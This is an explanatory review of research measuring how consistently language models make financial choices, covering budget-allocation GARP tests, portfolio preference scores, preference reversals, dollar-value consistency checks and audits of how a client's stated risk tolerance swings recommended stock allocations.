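The most demanding version of the test uses a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to check whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility function can together explain a model's bets. The model that always buys the heads asset would still pass, because the theorem allows any beliefs, and believing that heads is almost certain would explain all its purchases. A tester can reject that model only by also requiring it to treat the coin as fair.

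Andrews acknowledges that a model can satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and goals, so he offers the penalties as a complement to other training signals. Choosing the axioms also takes judgement, since the expected-utility version would penalize caution about unknown odds. He recommends giving the model a single role within each batch of questions, because a cautious retiree and a young professional need not agree. He would also word the same formal problem in several ways and penalize contradictions between the answers, so that the score also covers invariance. The paper is a proposal with proofs, and he does not train or test a model in it.

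Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, raise three practical objections to the penalty. It may disturb training unexpectedly, someone has to choose its weight, and the CCEI is sensitive to how an experimenter designs the budgets. They put the theory into the training data instead. They simulated 50,000 buyers with 50 purchases each, drawing bundles at random and keeping only those that did not contradict the buyer's earlier purchases. They then trained Chronos-2 further on these histories. Chronos-2 is an Amazon model for forecasting series of numbers, not a language model.

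They tested it on 154 real people who had each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. The model predicted each person's later choices from the first 35. The adjusted version's error, the distance between the predicted and actual bundles, was 31% lower than the original's for the next choice and 17–18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15. Over the next 10 choices, the adjusted version predicted more accurately for 121 people and less accurately for 33. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so training on perfectly consistent buyers helped predict the choices of inconsistent ones.

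It is less clear that the invented buyers' consistency caused the improvement. These buyers also kept to a budget of the same size as the real one and faced a similar range of prices, while the original Chronos-2 had no special training on budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev did not train a comparison model on buyers who kept to their budgets but made inconsistent choices, which would have separated the two explanations. They were also predicting what people would choose, and a good forecast of what someone like Dana tends to buy could reproduce the mistakes she is asking a chatbot to help her avoid.

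## Experiments with one or two variables

Economists and psychologists have long studied human choice with small artificial problems, and since 2023 they have given the same problems to language models. A typical problem describes each option by two numbers, such as an expected return and a measure of risk, and contains no facts about a client. Because very little besides those numbers can justify a change of answer, a tester can tell a failure of dominance, transitivity or invariance from a sensible response to new facts.

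### Dividing a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran GARP tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. Depending on the version of the test, the goods were two risky assets, a payment today and a payment in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model completed each of the four versions 100 times, making 10,000 decisions in total.

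With risky assets, 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP and the average CCEI was 0.998. The worst result came from sharing money with a stranger, where 81 runs satisfied GARP. The 347 Americans recruited for the study had average CCEIs between 0.963 and 0.985 on the same problems. The problems were hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP.

Then they changed how the prompt stated prices, for example from "1 point = 0.5 units" to "2 points = 1 unit", which is the same price. The average CCEI fell to 0.901 for risky assets and to 0.698 for sharing money. The model also nearly stopped reacting to prices. With risky assets, the correlation between an asset's relative price and the relative quantity bought went from −0.98 to −0.05. When the model instead picked one of 11 ready-made bundles from each budget, its average CCEI for risky assets fell to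 0.843. People did worse in the new formats too, but their scores fell by less. A tester using only the original wording would have concluded that GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people do.

Chen and colleagues also told the model to act as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with only an elementary education, and its choices hardly changed. They saw this as reassuring evidence against bias. The same consistency would be less reassuring in a financial adviser, because elderly and young clients often have good reasons to weigh money now against money later differently.

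### Choosing between two portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve more recent models in June 2026 by offering them pairs of portfolios. In one pair, option A had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (how widely returns vary around their average) of 10%, and option B had 12% and 20%. The model had to reply with one letter. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which gave 170 possible portfolios.

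Seven of the twelve models have publicly available weights: Gemma 2 (9B), Gemma 4 (31B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Ministral 3 (8B) and Qwen 3 (8B and 14B), where B means billion weights. The other five are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All twelve answered without reasoning first, and several were already old by 2026 standards.

Restricting the reply to one letter has a technical advantage. Before it writes anything, a language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next piece of text, and it turns these scores into probabilities. At the standard setting for randomness, the odds of answering A rather than B are

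P(A)/P(B) = exp(u_A − u_B),

where u_A and u_B are the two logits. If A's logit is higher by 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe people who choose with some randomness, with u standing for how much the person values an option. They have to estimate u from a person's choices. Buchanan and Foster could read it directly from the seven open models. For the other five, they mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

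They scored each model on six tests, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Test | What passing requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Replying with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a worse option gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
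| Transitivity | No cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Giving two identical portfolios equal odds | 0.000 (Gemma 4 and others) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 (Gemma 4) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but their results table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a score that means about one in seven of the chains they scored contained a cycle. Four models scored a perfect 1.

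The perfect scores for monotonicity are real but undemanding. A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is better for anyone who dislikes risk, and a model only has to compare two pairs of numbers to notice it. (A client who enjoys risk could disagree, so this is a conditional test in the sense of the previous section.)

The reflexivity scores measure how strongly the position of an option affects the answer. When A and B are the same portfolio, an unbiased model gives each letter a probability of 50%. A model that answers A 90% of the time scores 0.2. Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000, so each nearly always picked one letter. Buchanan and Foster call this bias harmless because either letter leads to the same portfolio and because, they write, the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical.

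Their appendix contradicts the last part. They showed the seven open models each pair of portfolios twice, swapping their order the second time, and counted how often a model chose the same letter both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive according to a fitted formula. The 42% matters less, because an investor loses little by picking either one. The 14% is more worrying, since most questions people ask an adviser are about trade-offs.

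The bias also limits what can be concluded from the good scores in the table. Except in the completeness and reflexivity tests, Buchanan and Foster combined the answers from different orders before scoring them, which removed the effect of position. This is a sensible way to measure a model's preferences apart from its bias. But Dana would see the options in one order and get one answer, so the answers she got could be less transitive than the scores suggest.

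### A worse third option

Adding a portfolio that is worse than both A and B shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Buchanan and Foster score this test as 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds of choosing A over B change in either direction. If a model prefers A by 4 to 1, and adding a worse portfolio C reduces this to 2 to 1, then k is 2 and the score is 0.67. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

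This may be less serious than it sounds. If the odds fall from 15,000:1 to 1,000:1, the model still chooses A practically every time, yet it scores as badly as if they had fallen from 15:1 to 1:1. Models with strong preferences therefore tend to score lower. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of one model to have the same risk attitude but different strengths of preference, and the score fell from 0.95 for the copy with the weakest preferences to 0.50 for the one with the strongest. They conclude that a model's ranking of the options is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when two options are close.

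### The models' own attitudes to risk

None of these prompts says how much risk the investor wants, so each model has to supply an attitude of its own. Buchanan and Foster estimated it by fitting the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β is higher for a more cautious chooser. All twelve models came out as risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

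These differences are large enough to change a recommendation. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 35%. The formula ranks the safer portfolio higher if β is above 0.0054. GPT-4o's estimate is 0.007 and GPT-4o mini's is 0.004, so two models from the same company should recommend different portfolios to the same person.

A β of 0.003 to 0.011 corresponds to a risk aversion of roughly 0.6 to 2.3 in Merton's rule (the conversion multiplies β by 200 and ignores the small μ² term). With the 5% premium and 20% volatility used earlier, an investor with a risk aversion in this range would hold at least half of their wealth in stocks under Merton's rule, and all of it for most of the twelve models' values. The models are risk-averse, but much less so than the client with a risk aversion of 5, who should hold 25% in stocks.

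However, each model probably does not have a single attitude to risk. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a more compact layout, Ministral 3's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and it was no longer unusually cautious. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, making it almost indifferent to risk. The estimates for other models changed less, and Gemma 4's stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 in all three layouts tested.

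Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering increased position bias in all four small open models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds favoring the first option rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. The result may not apply to the reasoning models that companies now sell, which are much more capable.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

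Suppose one gamble pays $10 with a 90% chance and another pays $30 with a 30% chance. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble when they can have only one, but ask a higher price for the riskier one when selling each. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, called *preference reversal*, in 1971.

Advice with this pattern exposes a client to a money pump. If a chatbot tells Dana that the safer gamble is worth $8 and the riskier one $9, but advises her to choose the safer one, she could buy the riskier gamble for $9, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for $8, losing $1.

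Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 all produced such reversals in a preregistered experiment, whose write-up is still a draft. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles like the one above, plus eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, each model received separate requests to choose between the gambles, to set a selling price for one and to set a selling price for the other. It received each request ten times in each of three formats, at both its provider's lowest and highest reasoning settings, which affect how much a model works through a problem before it answers. There were 25,920 requests in total.

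To measure inconsistency, let q be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and r the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble is above a randomly drawn price for the riskier one, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, its choices and prices disagree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. In the main format, the average rate across the four models was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Rates were low on the pairs with a dominant gamble.

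The direction of the disagreements suggests that they are not just noise. The model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%, whereas noise should produce both kinds about equally often. At the highest reasoning settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. The overall rate of 48.4% could be noise on its own, because a model that answered both questions by tossing a coin would have a rate of 50%.

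The gap between q and r separates systematic disagreement from noise, because it is the smallest amount of disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce. In the example, it is 45 points. The gap averaged 34.2 points at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1 at the highest. Some of it is due to chance, since ten answers give only a rough estimate of q. But the gap fell by 7 points while the total rate fell by almost 18, so more reasoning seems to have removed more of the noise than of the underlying conflict between choosing and pricing.

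Nobody has established why the conflict occurs. A common explanation for the same pattern in people is that a question about choice draws attention to the chance of winning, while a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize. This may be true of models too. They may also have learned the pattern from the many published descriptions of it. Either way, a firm's software that used a model to choose between two funds on one screen and score them on another could rank the funds differently on the two screens.

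### Whether dollar values fit together

A stricter test uses the sizes of the stated values as well as their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models a short description of what a person wants, such as a low fare or a short trip, and asked them to act on it. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two. If each item has a fixed dollar value, the answers must be consistent with each other.

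Suppose hotel X costs $200 a night and hotel Y costs $350, and a tester asks about them in three ways.

| Method | The model's answers | Advantage of Y over X |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Y could cost $50 more | $50 |
| Chain through hotel M | M beats X by $30, and Y beats M by $40 | $70 |
| Separate valuations | X is worth $300, and Y is worth $420 | ($420 − $350) − ($300 − $200) = −$30 |

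All three numbers should be equal. The direct comparison and the chain differ by $20, or 7% of the average price of $275. The direct comparison and the separate valuations differ by $80, or 29%, and would lead to booking different hotels.

Ford and colleagues ran these two checks in July 2026 on six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They wrote 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels and sent each question 15 times to every model, for a total of 27,000 answers. They compared averages so that random variation between answers would not count as inconsistency.

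In 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, separate valuations disagreed with direct comparisons by more than chance would explain. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in 6 of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 of 48 for GPT-5.5. Chains did somewhat better, disagreeing with direct comparisons in 6% to 69% of cases and rarely reversing the preferred offer.

The researchers also looked for the set of dollar values that best reproduced all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels, or $104 to $247 a night. This comparison makes the hotel answers look worse than it should, because the flight questions covered 19 items and the hotel questions only three, and a fit with more values to adjust can absorb more of the inconsistency. Some of the hotel offers were also absurd, such as a half-star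 room for $1,000.

Qwen 3.6 had the fewest statistically clear failures but the largest error on hotels. Its answers presumably varied more from one request to the next, which makes an inconsistency of a given size harder to prove. A tester who counted only the clear failures would have ranked it the most consistent of the six models.

In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues split a change in one feature, such as an apartment's floor area, into a chain of steps, then increased the number of steps. For GPT-5.5, the average gap between the direct answer for the whole change and the sum of the answers for each step grew from 6% of the price with two steps to 12% with 16. For GPT-OSS, it grew from 8% to 36%. The experiment used only four such chains, and the gap did not grow at every stage for every model, but the result is a reason not to build a large comparison out of many small ones.

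The main objection to the test is that it assumes an item's dollar value does not depend on the person's budget. A renter who can afford $2,000 a month might give $2,000 as her maximum for both a good apartment and a better one. If both cost $1,500, she might still pay $300 more for the better one. She would fail the check against separate valuations without contradicting herself. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes binding budgets. This problem affects the check against chains less, because it does not require a maximum price, and most of the models often failed that check too. The researchers did not give the questions to people, so it is unknown whether the models are less consistent than the clients they would advise.

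### Right beliefs and wrong choices

A model may know the odds and still choose badly. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested this on eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each model played 100 games of six rounds, choosing between a bond and a stock in each round. The bond always paid $3. The stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10 and a 25% chance of losing $10, or bad, with those chances reversed. The model had to work out from the payoffs which kind of stock it was.

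On average, a good stock earns $5 a round and a bad one loses $5. To maximize its average payoff, a model should therefore buy the stock only when the probability that it is good exceeds 80%. Starting from even odds, one gain raises this probability to 75%, which is not enough, and a second raises it to 90%.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture and asked what past events it brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a successful marriage proposal to a sports team in defeat, and Zheng told the models that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment. The models still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. The probabilities they gave for the stock being good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. If the models had acted on those probabilities, they would have earned significantly more.

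The models' beliefs may be steadier than their choices partly because of when Zheng asked about them. In the main experiment, the choice came right after the picture, and the question about probability came later, after the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after the picture, the picture affected the stated probabilities as well.

The pictures affected the GPT-5 models less than the older models. That is encouraging, but the risk still matters for chatbots because people rarely type only the relevant facts. If a user mentions her sister's wedding before asking about stocks, the wedding should not affect the answer.

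In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between beliefs and preferences in older models. They asked twelve versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama classic psychology questions, ten testing beliefs, such as judgments of probability, and six testing preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five correctly and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

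On questions about preferences, more advanced models made more of the mistakes that people typically make. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus, the largest, to four. A well-known pair of questions from 1979 illustrates this kind of mistake. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people choose the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

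Bini and colleagues suggest that the human-like preferences come partly from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, but they did not test this. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility made its answers modestly more rational, but adding more useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the study began in 2023 and tested no models newer than the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. Its results are therefore better evidence of how biases can change between versions than of how any chatbot Dana would use today behaves.

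### Training a risk attitude into a model

If a model's attitude to risk doesn't suit a client, a firm can try to change that attitude. Buchanan and Foster did this by *fine-tuning* Llama 3.1 8B, which means training it further on a narrower task. They picked a target β, used their formula to calculate the odds that a chooser with that β would pick one portfolio over the other in each pair, and adjusted the model's weights until its odds were close to the calculated ones. They made two versions, one with a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and one with a target of 0.0045.

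On pairs that the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both lie just outside the intervals calculated from the standard errors they report. The misses are too small to matter for a portfolio.

Getting the risk attitude right did not by itself make the model ignore irrelevant features. An earlier version of the training also hit both targets, but its scores on the test with a worse third option were only 0.59 and 0.36. A later version added penalties for favouring a position and for reacting to a worse third option, among other faults, and the scores rose to 0.80 and 0.95. Reflexivity was about 0.99 in both final models. A small drawback was that 5 of 120 chains of choices now formed cycles in the more cautious model.

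Zheng's results show that fine-tuning can also change risk-taking unintentionally. He trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented positive financial news and another on invented negative financial news. The first copy chose the stock 59% of the time and the second 34%. Restaurant reviews had a similar but smaller effect: the model chose the stock 51% of the time after training on positive reviews and 42% after training on negative ones. A bank that fine-tuned a chatbot on cheerful customer-service transcripts might therefore make the chatbot's investment suggestions riskier, and it would not find out unless it repeated its tests afterward.

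Buchanan and Foster's method also gives a model a single attitude to risk, while an adviser needs a different one for each client. A firm could train separate models for cautious and adventurous clients, but it would still have to choose one for Dana based on her age, debts, income and dependants.

### What the small problems leave out

The models in the 2026 experiments nearly always recognized an option that was better in every respect, and once the effect of position was removed, most of them rarely chose in cycles. The GPT models also updated probabilities well. Models often failed when an option moved to another position, when the wording or layout changed, and when they had to give a price instead of making a choice. More reasoning reduced the conflict between choices and prices, but much of it remained. None of the experiments included Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which Bakshi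 and colleagues audited, so the newest models may do better.

Models may also do better because many of these problems come from famous papers, which are probably in their training data. A model can learn the accepted answer to a textbook gamble without learning to apply the principle elsewhere. Changing the numbers reduces this risk, but the format of the problem is still recognizable.

The good results on dominance are the least relevant to financial advice, because Dana seldom has an option that is better in every way. Stocks offer her a higher return but more risk, and repaying her loan saves interest but leaves her with less cash for an emergency. In these experiments, irrelevant features influenced choices most when the options had competing advantages like these.

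The portfolio experiments also cannot show whether a recommendation is suitable, because they give the model two numbers per option and no client. A tester cannot use them to check whether the model would give Dana's debts too much weight, or overlook her children when her investment horizon is long.

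## Audits that vary a whole client profile

A tester can only find out whether a model overlooks Dana's children by mentioning them in the prompt. Since 2025, several research groups have given models fuller client descriptions, some invented and some drawn from real households, and recorded the portfolios the models recommended. The researchers still had no correct answers to compare these portfolios with, but they could measure which facts changed a recommendation, how much it changed, and whether anything about the client justified the change.

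### Which facts decide the portfolio

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, investigated which facts about a client determine a model's advice. They were looking for *heuristic collapse*, their term for when a decision that should rest on many facts depends on only one or two. Reading the advice won't reveal this, because an explanation can mention a client's age, debts and children even when the recommended percentages depend on something else.

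They first invented 1,000 clients, who differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, timeline, education and marital status. They chose the combinations by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides the range of each fact into equal slices, uses every slice equally often, and shuffles the facts independently. In real life, older people tend to have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to age or savings. Among the invented clients, no two numerical facts had a correlation above 0.07. The drawback is that some of these clients are unlikely, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings.

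Four OpenAI models then acted as the adviser: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each divided every client's money among 20 products, from a high-yield savings account to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes.

For each class, they fitted a *surrogate*, a simple statistical model that predicts the recommended percentage from the client's facts and serves as a readable approximation of the response function. They tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a ridge regression, a type of linear model, and kept whichever did better on clients left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o's recommended share of stocks, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation, so GPT-4o was following a fairly simple rule.

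A surrogate also shows how much each fact contributes to the predictions. If sⱼ is fact j's share of the total, the index of *feature concentration* is

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The index equals 1 when one fact has all the influence and 1/k when k facts have equal influence. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.88, age 0.05, income 0.04 and horizon 0.03, the index is 0.7744 + 0.0025 + 0.0016 + 0.0009, or about 0.78. Four equal shares would give 0.25. GPT-4o's actual index for stocks was 0.780, with 88% of the weight on stated risk tolerance.

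Because the index squares each share, small shares barely affect it. If a new version of the model in this example ignored the horizon and that share went to age, the index would rise by only 0.003. A tester can therefore use the index to detect one dominant fact, but not to check whether a minor one, such as Dana's children, affects the model's output at all. The shares also mean little when the surrogate predicts badly, so Ross and Lo report both numbers together.

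The paper reports that risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight for most models and that GPT-5.4 spread its weight more widely. For stocks alone, its tables give 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini, so the last two fall just below that range. Income counted for very little. GPT-5.4's advice on cash depended most on the client's liquid assets, which is what an adviser planning an emergency fund would look at.

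A high index isn't always a defect. GPT-4o scored 0.704 for tax-advantaged accounts, mostly because its answer depended on whether the client had an education goal. The 20 products included a college savings plan, and whether a client is saving for college should largely determine whether the model recommends one.

Ross and Lo also tested whether looking things up would help. Models never used a search tool when it was simply available, and used it for 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged searching. Requiring a search reduced GPT-4o's index by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. They report a 16% rise for stocks, which looks like a sign error because risk tolerance's share fell from 88% to 81%, and the index can't exceed 0.69 when the largest share is 81%. The effect was small among the newer models and varied in direction. Risk tolerance's share for stocks fell from 55%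 to 51% in GPT-5.4 and rose from 54% to 63% in GPT-5.4 Mini.

Searching also made portfolios a little more diversified, but in the three GPT-5.4 models it made them more alike across clients. Ross and Lo suspect that the search results led the models to recommend the same current products to everyone.

### Whether one fact should dominate

Merton's rule uses only one fact about the client, risk aversion, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would get the highest possible index. Christian Fieberg and co-authors tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in 2025 and found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg's team considered this reliance broadly appropriate.

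Ross and Lo object that suitability covers a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it. A client who calls herself aggressive but has large debts and needs her money in two years should not get an aggressive portfolio. The objection is good, but the index only partly supports it because the shares are averages over all 1,000 clients. A model could respond strongly to debt in the few cases where debt is dangerous, and debt's average share would still be small.

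They also object that people's statements about their own risk tolerance are unreliable. If the answer to one question decides most of the portfolio, a careless answer is expensive.

### When the same person answers twice

In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues measured how much a household's risk answer changes the stock allocation that language models recommend. They drew 800 households that had at least $5,000 in financial assets and in which the same person had answered the risk question in 2007 and 2009. They wrote two profiles for each household, with the same 2007 age, education, income, net worth and financial assets but different risk answers. Seven models each replied with one number, the share of financial assets to hold in stocks.

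The *swing* is the average change in the recommended stock share when the person's 2009 answer replaces their 2007 answer. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Model | Swing, all 800 households | Swing where the answer changed | Identical prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
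| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The recommended share in stocks changed by 20 percentage points or more for 23% to 35% of households, depending on the model. Each step up the risk scale raised that share by 19.5 to 28.5 points. If Dana ticked the next box up from "average", roughly $10,000 to $14,000 of her $50,000 would move into stocks.

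The result held up when Bakshi and colleagues varied the test. They reworded the prompt in three ways, one of which told the model to act as a fiduciary, and no rewording changed a model's swing by more than 2.5 points. Setting the models' randomness to zero made no detectable difference. They also repeated the test outside the financial crisis, with 171 people in Switzerland and Germany who had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 on two occasions six months apart. The swing was 11 to 18 points.

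They also asked for advice for 100 households from the 2022 survey at each of the eleven answers from 0 to 10, keeping everything else fixed. The recommended share rose by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points per point on the scale, almost in a straight line through the middle and more slowly near the top. Going from 0 to 10 added between 48 and 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households when the answer was 0, whatever their age or wealth.

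The share these households would be likely to hold in stocks varies much less with risk tolerance than the models' recommendations do. In the survey, each additional point on the risk tolerance scale is associated with a stock share 0.9 percentage points higher, after controlling for the same facts. This implies a share of 26% at one end of the scale and 37% at the other. Real portfolios are not a standard of good advice, since many people never get round to changing theirs, but the gap shows how unusual it would be for a household to act on its stated risk tolerance as strongly as the models do.

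The curves show that the effect of the risk answer depends on age. One point on the risk scale moved the recommended stock share by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for clients aged 60 and over. The models limit how much stock they recommend to older clients. At an answer of 10, they recommended 85% on average for the younger group and 55% for the older. Such a cap is sensible, but it means that a careless answer changes young clients' advice more. Young clients also change their answers more often. In the main audit, the average swing was 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10.0 for people aged 60 and over. Poorer households had larger swings too, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers held age, income and education fixed.

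### How much the advice should move

A client who becomes more willing to take risks should usually hold more stocks, so some movement is right. To work out how much movement is right, Bakshi and colleagues used *classical test theory*, which psychologists developed for exam scores. In this theory, the stated answer x is the sum of a true attitude t and noise e. The *reliability* ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. They estimated ρ as the correlation between people's answers in 2007 and 2009, which was 0.47.

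An adviser also knows the client's other facts, and these alone predict 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21). If m is the answer that the facts predict, the best linear estimate of the true attitude is

t̂ = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

The four answers run from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If people with Dana's facts typically answer 1.8, the estimate of her attitude is 1.87 when she answers 2 and 2.20 when she answers 3. A one-step change in her answer therefore changes the estimate by only a third of a step. GPT-6.1 Sol changes its advice by about 27 points for each step in her answer, but under this benchmark it should change it by about 9.

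The benchmark applies the model's own rule for turning a client's attitude into a stock allocation, but uses the estimated attitude instead of the raw answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the right portfolio. To find that rule, the researchers had to know how a model responds when it isn't already allowing for noise, so they told each model that answers to this question are very reliable and recorded its advice again. Five models responded almost exactly as they had without the note. Claude Haiku 5.5's usual response was 89% as large as its response with the note, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as large. Measured against this benchmark, the swings in advice ranged from 2.4 times (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 3.3 times (Mistral Large 4) what the answers' reliability would justify.

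Those ratios are largely arithmetic. A model that makes no allowance for noise will come out near 1/λ, or about 3, whatever else it does. What the researchers really found is that most models take the answer at face value. Whether that is a mistake, and how large a one, depends on five assumptions:

- the answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude;
- the noise is also unrelated to the client's other facts;
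- a model's advice is linear in the answer and the facts;
- the correlation between the two answers measures reliability;
- the response under the "very reliable" note contains no hidden allowance for noise.

The assumption of linearity holds only roughly, because the curve has zeros at the bottom and a cap for older clients. The assumption about reliability matters more. The 2008 crisis changed some people's minds, and real changes of mind make the answers look less reliable than they are. With the six-month retest reliability of 0.57, the models overreacted by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of, six models still overreacted by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was statistically in line with the benchmark. The last assumption cannot be tested from outside. If a model ignored the note and was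 already discounting the answer, the benchmark discounts it twice and overstates the overreaction.

### Attempts to steady the advice

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues told the models that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again, which cut the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell to 5.2 points, close to its benchmark.

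However, the models did not use the warning well. They gave more weight to age and moved all clients toward a moderate allocation. The share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. Moving a "no risk" client to 22% corrects an error if she ticked that answer by mistake but overrules her if she meant it, and a single answer can't show which happened.

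Adding people's answers to three questions about how likely they would be to buy particular investments did little to help. Swings fell for most models, but the differences between clients shrank about as much, so the advice became more uniform rather than more accurate about each person. It also became more cautious, with the stock share falling by 6 to 12 points. These questions were about specific products, so a properly designed questionnaire might still do better. In theory, averaging the answers to three equally good versions of the original question would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73.

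Asking the client what she meant was the remedy that worked. In this test, each of 200 households had a previous answer on file and gave a new one a step away from it. A scripted adviser asked whether the difference was deliberate. Depending on the version of the script, the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement or that she had changed her mind. A good adviser should disregard the new answer if it was a mistake and follow it if she had changed her mind.

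| What the model had to go on | Movement after a slip | Movement after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The client's clarification | 1.9 | 36.8 |

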